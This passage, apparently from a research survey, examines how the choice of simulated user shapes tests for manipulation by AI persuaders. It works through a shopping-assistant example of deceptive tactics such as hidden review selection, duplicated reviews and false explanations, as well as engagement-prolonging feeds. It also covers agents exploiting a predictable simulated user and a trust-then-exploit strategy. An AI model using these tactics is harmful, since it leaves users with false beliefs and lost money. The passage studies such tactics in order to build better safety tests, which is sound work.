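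The missing information may instead come from another source that the user consults. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) considers a platform whose customers also read a review site that the platform can't see. Suppose 60% of reviews of good products are favourable, against 20% for bad ones. As the platform makes its recommendations more convincing, purchases jump at two points. The first is when a recommendation alone would make customers 25% confident that a product is good. Customers who have read a favourable review then start to buy, so purchases rise from zero to 60% for good products and 20% for bad ones. The second is at 67% confidence, when everyone buys. The platform can work out how reliable the reviews are from the size of these jumps. Its regret over T rounds, compared with a platform that knew the reviews' reliability, grows roughly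 as T to the power of 3/4.

When T is a million rounds, log²T is about 190, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000, although each bound also has a constant that depends on the problem.

Neither method uses repetition or framing, because these users don't respond to them. But in training, Li and Lin's sender can learn to exploit a user's mistaken prior, even if she updates on evidence perfectly. If the shopper overestimates how many products are good, the assistant will discover this from her purchases and recommend more bad ones, just as it could after raising her prior with a well-chosen description.

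### Changing the user and keeping the rest

Training the same system against different users is the clearest way to find out what a user model contributes. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court. Three small language models played the prosecution and presented evidence to a simulated court over three rounds. They trained either against courts that followed Bayes' rule or against courts that followed various rules, including conservatism, base-rate neglect and a preference for coherent explanations.

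Prosecutors trained on the mixture changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on Bayesians, even when GPT-5-mini played the court. Case studies suggest that the prosecutors trained on the mixture learned to emphasise causal links, anticipate counterarguments and use weak evidence more carefully. The gain is modest, and an honest advocate could use these tactics as readily as a manipulator. Cheng and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved, not whether they became less accurate, so we can't tell from this comparison which courts led prosecutors to learn more manipulation.

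Another check is to test the trained system with a different user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained to carry out tasks for a user played by a language model. When that model gave very predictable replies, the agents' training reward rose steadily, but their performance rose and then fell when a different model played the user. They had learned to exploit the first model's predictable phrasing. More varied replies reduced the problem.

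A simulated user labelled Bayesian may also not follow Bayes' rule. When Cheng and colleagues told language models to update by Bayes' rule, the models still convicted more often if the most incriminating evidence came first. Training small models to follow specified updating rules reduced their average error on settings outside the training range, but only to between 17 and 23 percentage points. A prosecutor trained against such a "Bayesian" court may therefore learn to put its strongest evidence first, although the order would not change the final verdict of a court that followed Bayes' rule.

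## What does each user model hide about manipulation risk?

Each user model hides the manipulation tactics that don't work on its simulated user. A test with an informed Bayesian user misses most tactics, while a test with a boundedly rational user finds mainly those that exploit her particular weakness.

### Four tactics and four users

Suppose again that a shopper starts out 30% confident that a product is good, buys at 50%, and gains $100 from a good product or loses $100 on a bad one. Reviews are favourable with probability 0.6 for good products and 0.4 for bad ones. The shopping assistant can use one of four tactics:

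- Known partial disclosure: it announces that it recommends every good product and three out of seven bad ones, and keeps to this.
- Hidden selection: it reads ten reviews and shows her the three most favourable, without telling her that it chose them.
- Ten copies: it picks one review at random and, if the review is favourable, shows it ten times under different names.
- False interpretation: she has already read two unfavourable reviews followed by three favourable ones, and it falsely tells her that the first two were about an old version.

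Each user makes at most one kind of mistake. The naive Bayesian misjudges selection but recognises copies, while the user with correlation neglect accounts for selection but not copying. The interpretation-adopting user believes the story about the old version, which the other three users dismiss as sales talk.

| Tactic | Informed Bayesian | Naive Bayesian | Correlation neglect | Interpretation-adopting |
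|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known partial disclosure | Buys 60% of the time; $0 | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden selection | Never buys | Buys 88% of the time; false belief; −$29 | Never buys | Never buys |
| Ten copies | Never buys | Never buys | Buys 46% of the time; false belief; −$10 | Never buys |
| False interpretation | Never buys | Never buys | Never buys | Always buys; false belief; −$22 |

The dollar figures are average gains per product, and the last row covers only products with that record of reviews. "False belief" means the tactic makes her beliefs less accurate on average.

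Known partial disclosure works equally well on all four users because it gives them no chance to make their particular mistakes, so a tester can't use it to tell them apart.

Hidden selection raises the naive user's belief that the product is good from 30% to 59%, because the assistant can find three favourable reviews for 99% of good products and 83% of bad ones. The informed user knows this and reaches only 34%. As in the earlier examples, the correct figure is 39%, but ten copies bring the user with correlation neglect to 96% and the false story brings the interpretation-adopting user to 59%.

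Each simulated user has only one weakness, so each harmful tactic works on exactly one user. Real people can have several weaknesses, and a tactic may need more than one to work. Suppose the assistant picks the most favourable of ten reviews and shows it ten times. The naive user recognises the copies, and her belief stops at 39%. The user with correlation neglect knows that almost any product has one favourable review, so the ten copies raise her belief only to 31%. But the belief of a user who makes both mistakes reaches 96%. The assistant sells to her almost every time, and she loses $40 per product on average. A tester who tried the two weaknesses separately would conclude that this tactic was harmless.

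### What an informed Bayesian user can't show

I. J. Good's theorem implies that an informed Bayesian does not lose on average from free information, so a test that finds no such loss provides no evidence about the AI system.

Her preferences can't change either. A video app could teach her that she enjoys celebrity gossip more than she expected, but it couldn't change how much she enjoys it. The recommenders that gained engagement by changing users' tastes could not have done so with her.

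An informed Bayesian model also has to count any change of mind as learning. Suppose a real person's confidence in a business idea rises from 30% to 60% after a flattering conversation. A tester who models this person as an informed Bayesian must conclude that the chatbot supplied evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, even if it supplied only flattery.

There is still a case for starting with Bayesian users. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) points out that a modeller can always give users beliefs that make persuasion succeed almost by assumption, for example by having them take every message at face value. People also have reason to form correct beliefs when the stakes are high. But Little considers partisan media a hard case for the Bayesian approach, because they seem to shift their audience's beliefs on average and over long periods. A simple explanation is that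 viewers don't fully allow for their sources' bias, and he cites direct evidence of this among heavy Fox News viewers.

### When the target is the user's time

Even an informed Bayesian user can spend far more time on a platform than she would like. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) studies a platform that tries to hold a user's attention for as long as possible. The user wants information that will help her make a decision, and she can leave whenever she likes. The platform knows her preferences perfectly and controls what she sees. She can absorb only a limited amount of information per hour.

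In their example, she must choose between two options that are equally likely to be right. Say the right choice gains her $1, the wrong one loses her $1, and her time is worth $2 an hour. Because of the limit on what she can absorb, the platform can give her weak hints quickly or strong hints slowly. If she could decide, she would choose hints that are right 73% of the time and take about 7 minutes to arrive on average. Her gain, minus the cost of her time, would be 24 cents.

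The platform prefers hints that are right 92% of the time but take about 25 minutes to arrive. A hint improves her decision by 85 cents, but waiting for it uses 85 cents' worth of her time, so she gains nothing. She stays because waiting is always just barely worthwhile. She learns nothing until the hint arrives, so if no hint has come after an hour, she faces the same choice as when she started. On a real platform, this would look like a feed of mostly irrelevant posts with an occasional very informative one.

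Hébert and Zhong prove that a platform with this much control always leaves the user no better off than if she had never opened it. The result depends on the platform being able to send rare messages that sharply change her beliefs. If her beliefs can only change gradually, she gets the full benefit under some conditions.

The manipulation tests used so far barely detect this. She loses nothing compared with staying away, and her beliefs become more accurate than if she had chosen the hints herself. A user who controls what she sees would be 24 cents better off, but the loss appears only if the tester makes that comparison.

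Other models include further ways to prolong a visit. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) shows that a platform can produce any achievable pattern of viewing times with information that makes those still watching steadily more uncertain. In *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), an expert wants to prolong a consultation with a client. If the client is more impatient than the expert, the expert reveals a little information early on to postpone the rest.

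To detect such strategies, a tester has to let the simulated user leave and count the time she spends as a loss. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues do neither. A tester can also inspect the chatbot's messages directly, which doesn't require a model of the user. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes instructions for an evaluator to flag cliffhangers, unresolved threads that give the user a reason to return, and the withholding of information that the chatbot could give at once. However, the instructions also cover phrases such as "I'm always here for you", which may be harmless, and the evaluator could easily miss a slow feed in which no single message looks suspicious.

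### What a boundedly rational user can't show

With a boundedly rational user, a tester may only rediscover the weakness the designer put in. In the table, the user with correlation neglect falls for copies because her program multiplies her odds once per copy, so her purchases are not evidence that people do the same. The test can still show whether the AI system finds and uses the weakness, as trained chatbots have done.

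The results can also depend on details that seem unimportant. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares four simulations of filter bubbles. Two attribute the bubbles to the recommender, and two to users' own preferences and behaviour. In one of the latter, a user likes an item more each time she interacts with it, so some narrowing is built in. But some of the studies measure whether one user's choices become more alike over time, and others measure whether different users' choices become more like each other's, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the user models.

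Winecoff and colleagues then replicated one of the four studies, which measured how far recommenders make similar users consume the same items. The original study matched each user with the one the algorithm currently considered most similar, and found that every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would. The replication at first matched users by their true tastes, which is also a reasonable choice. Although this changed only one line of code out of hundreds, two of the recommenders now made users less alike than the ideal one did.

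A boundedly rational user may also lack defences that real people have. Suppose a shopper notices that ten reviews are nearly identical and suspects the assistant of copying them. If she thinks assistants copy reviews for 80% of bad products but only 20% of good ones, the copying has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Her confidence that the product is good falls to 14%, whereas the single review would have raised it to 39%. An assistant trained on users with correlation neglect would learn to copy reviews, which would drive this shopper away.

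Testers can also miss useful persuasion. Suppose the first two reviews really were about an old version, and the assistant says so. As she did after the lie, the interpretation-adopting user raises her belief to 59% and buys, but now 59% is correct and she gains $18 on average. A tester who measures only how far her belief moves would treat honest help and deception alike, so the tester has to vary the facts while keeping the message the same.

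### Why behaviour alone often can't settle the matter

Testers may not be able to tell which model fits real people by watching them, because a Bayesian can make choices that look foolish to someone who doesn't know what information she had. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (De Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) describes a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she invests twice, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. She invests once and then pulls out, which loses 1 whatever the conditions are. Not investing at all would have been better in either case, but she may have received good news before the first round and bad news after it.

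A whole population gives more away. If a share x of such executives pull out, each of them loses 1, while the rest gain at most 2. Investing must have been worthwhile on average when they started, so:

2 × (1 − x) − x ≥ 0

This means x can be at most two-thirds. According to de Oliveira and Lamba, if more than two-thirds of people pull out, they can't all be Bayesians facing this decision.

Other papers examine how much a researcher must know to rule out a Bayesian explanation. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, write that Shmaya and Yariv had shown that Bayesian updating can explain any sequence of reports about which state is most likely, unless the researcher knows something about the person's information. *Revealed Information* (2024) assumes the researcher knows the person's prior, her utility and how often she takes each action, but not whether her actions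 were right. Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, assumes the researcher also knows how often she takes each action in each state.

In the shopping example, a tester who sees one purchase can't rule out any of the four users. A tester who also knows the shopper's prior of 30%, her payoffs and her purchase rate can tell that the 88% rate under hidden selection is too high for an informed Bayesian, who would buy at most 60% of the time. But the 46% rate produced by ten copies is within that limit, so to detect the shopper's mistake in that case, the tester also has to know which products were good. Only 39% of the copied favourable reviews are for good products, so a shopper who understood her situation wouldn't buy after seeing them.

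The tester also needs to know the shopper's prior. Otherwise, even the 88% rate could come from an informed Bayesian who started at 44% or more. Even with a known prior, the shopper could be a Bayesian with false beliefs about how the reviews were produced. If she believes that ten copies are ten independent reviews, she would reach 96% by Bayes' rule. Her choices alone can't show whether she reasons badly or is misinformed, but the tester could tell her about the copies and see whether she changes her mind.

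Comparing people who see the same information can also reveal a false assumption about them. Deb and Renou study people who share a prior, see the same messages and want to pick the option that matches the truth. Suppose one shopper buys product A but not product B, and another buys B but not A. If both are Bayesians with stable preferences, their choices about A imply that the first shopper needs less confidence to buy, while their choices about B imply that the second does. So at least one assumption must be false. The tester doesn't need to know how good the products are or what the shoppers' priors were.

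Mensch's test can be used to look for a hidden sender without knowing the sender's objective. A sender that gains from persuasion does worse if it leaves users at their prior belief, so if the same choices could have occurred with some users still at their prior, the sender's policy wasn't optimal. For example, say shoppers initially think a product has a 30% chance of being good, and then see one impartial review. If 60% of reviews of good products and 20% of reviews of bad ones are favourable, shoppers who see an unfavourable review drop to 18% and don't buy. They would make the same choice if some of them were certain the product was bad and the rest were still at 30%, so this pattern is not optimal persuasion. But a real AI system may influence people suboptimally, and it would then fail this test for optimal persuasion too.

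### Building tests that don't depend on one user model

One remedy is to simulate deliberately extreme users. Yao and colleagues argue that realistic users are at least as hard to build as good recommenders, and that testers can use simple ones to look for rare but serious outcomes. For example, they would want to know if a food app would encourage even a few people to skip meals for dessert. Besides the "lazy" user, they simulate one who picks at random and one whose attraction or aversion to some kind of item the tester can adjust.

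Extreme users help reveal what a system might do to someone, but they can't show how many people are like them. They also cover only the weaknesses the designer thinks of, and the tactic of copying the best of ten reviews shows that combinations must be tested too.

A second remedy is to prove limits that hold for any user who chooses nearly optimally. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, study users who know the disclosure policy but may pick any option that is almost as good as the best one. If each option is the only best one in some state, and each state has only one best option, the sender's best payoff differs from its payoff with a perfectly rational user by at most:

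g ÷ (q × D)

Here, g is how much worse the shopper's choice may be than the best option, q is the probability of the least likely state, and D is the smallest loss from choosing wrongly when the truth is known. If she may accept an option that is $3 worse, the limit is 3 ÷ (0.3 × 100), or 10 percentage points, so the assistant's best sales are between 50% and 70%. A direct calculation gives a narrower range, from 58% to 62%.

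The limit covers small errors in belief and some kinds of noisy choice, but it is useless for large mistakes. When the user with correlation neglect buys after seeing ten copies, her choice is $22 worse than not buying, and the formula allows a difference of more than 70 percentage points.

Small errors also matter if the sender doesn't adjust to them. In the framing example, a slightly lower prior cut the assistant's sales from 60% to zero. Similarly, Yang and Zhang (2024) show in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* that an apple seller can lose every sale if the buyer values a good apple 2% less than the seller expected. A system trained on one simulated user could therefore look harmless when a tester tries it on a slightly different one, even though a small change to its policy would make it persuasive again.

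Yang and Zhang also find cases in which a sender that recommends only one option at a time gets at most half of what it could get with richer messages, so the earlier warning about allowing only "buy" and "don't buy" applies here too.

The guarantee is weaker for users who learn a sender's habits from experience. Suppose the shopper follows recommendations as long as they have paid off on average. The assistant could be honest about 100 products, earning her $3,000, then recommend the next 75 regardless of quality, losing her the $3,000. It would sell 105 of the 175 products, or 60%, the same share it could sell to an informed Bayesian.

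So the trick gains the assistant nothing here, but *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) shows that in other problems a sender can do much better against users who choose whatever has worked best on average. It also shows that if a user learns in such a way that she could not have done much better by consistently replacing any one of her choices with another, the sender's average gain can't be much higher than with a perfectly rational user, even if the sender keeps changing its policy. A tester could include both kinds of learner, since a user with a fixed rule would never reveal a system that first builds trust and then exploits it.

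The third remedy is to model the worst case for disclosure. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) describes a sender who can't fully control what the user learns. After the sender chooses a policy, the user may get more information from another source, such as a fact-checker, and the sender judges each policy by the leak that would hurt the sender most. If everything might leak under any policy, full disclosure is the best policy. In the shopping case, the assistant could then guarantee sales of at most 30%, which it can get by telling the truth.

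This suggests testing whether the system still influences simulated users when they have access to other sources. But the model's user is still Bayesian, so the model can't show what happens to someone who treats copies of the same information as independent evidence. An AI system may also be less cautious than the model's sender, especially if its training never penalised it for being found out.

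The worst case here is also the worst for the sender, but a safety test should use the worst case for the user. A tester could fix the AI system and search a range of simulated users for the one it harms most. It is hard to decide how wide that range should be. If it includes someone who buys whatever the assistant mentions, even an honest assistant will fail, because she loses money when it tells her a product is bad. Limiting the range to nearly optimal users excludes most of the mistakes in the table. Experiments on people can help set the limits, for instance by measuring how many copies people count as new evidence and how often they make other mistakes at the same time.
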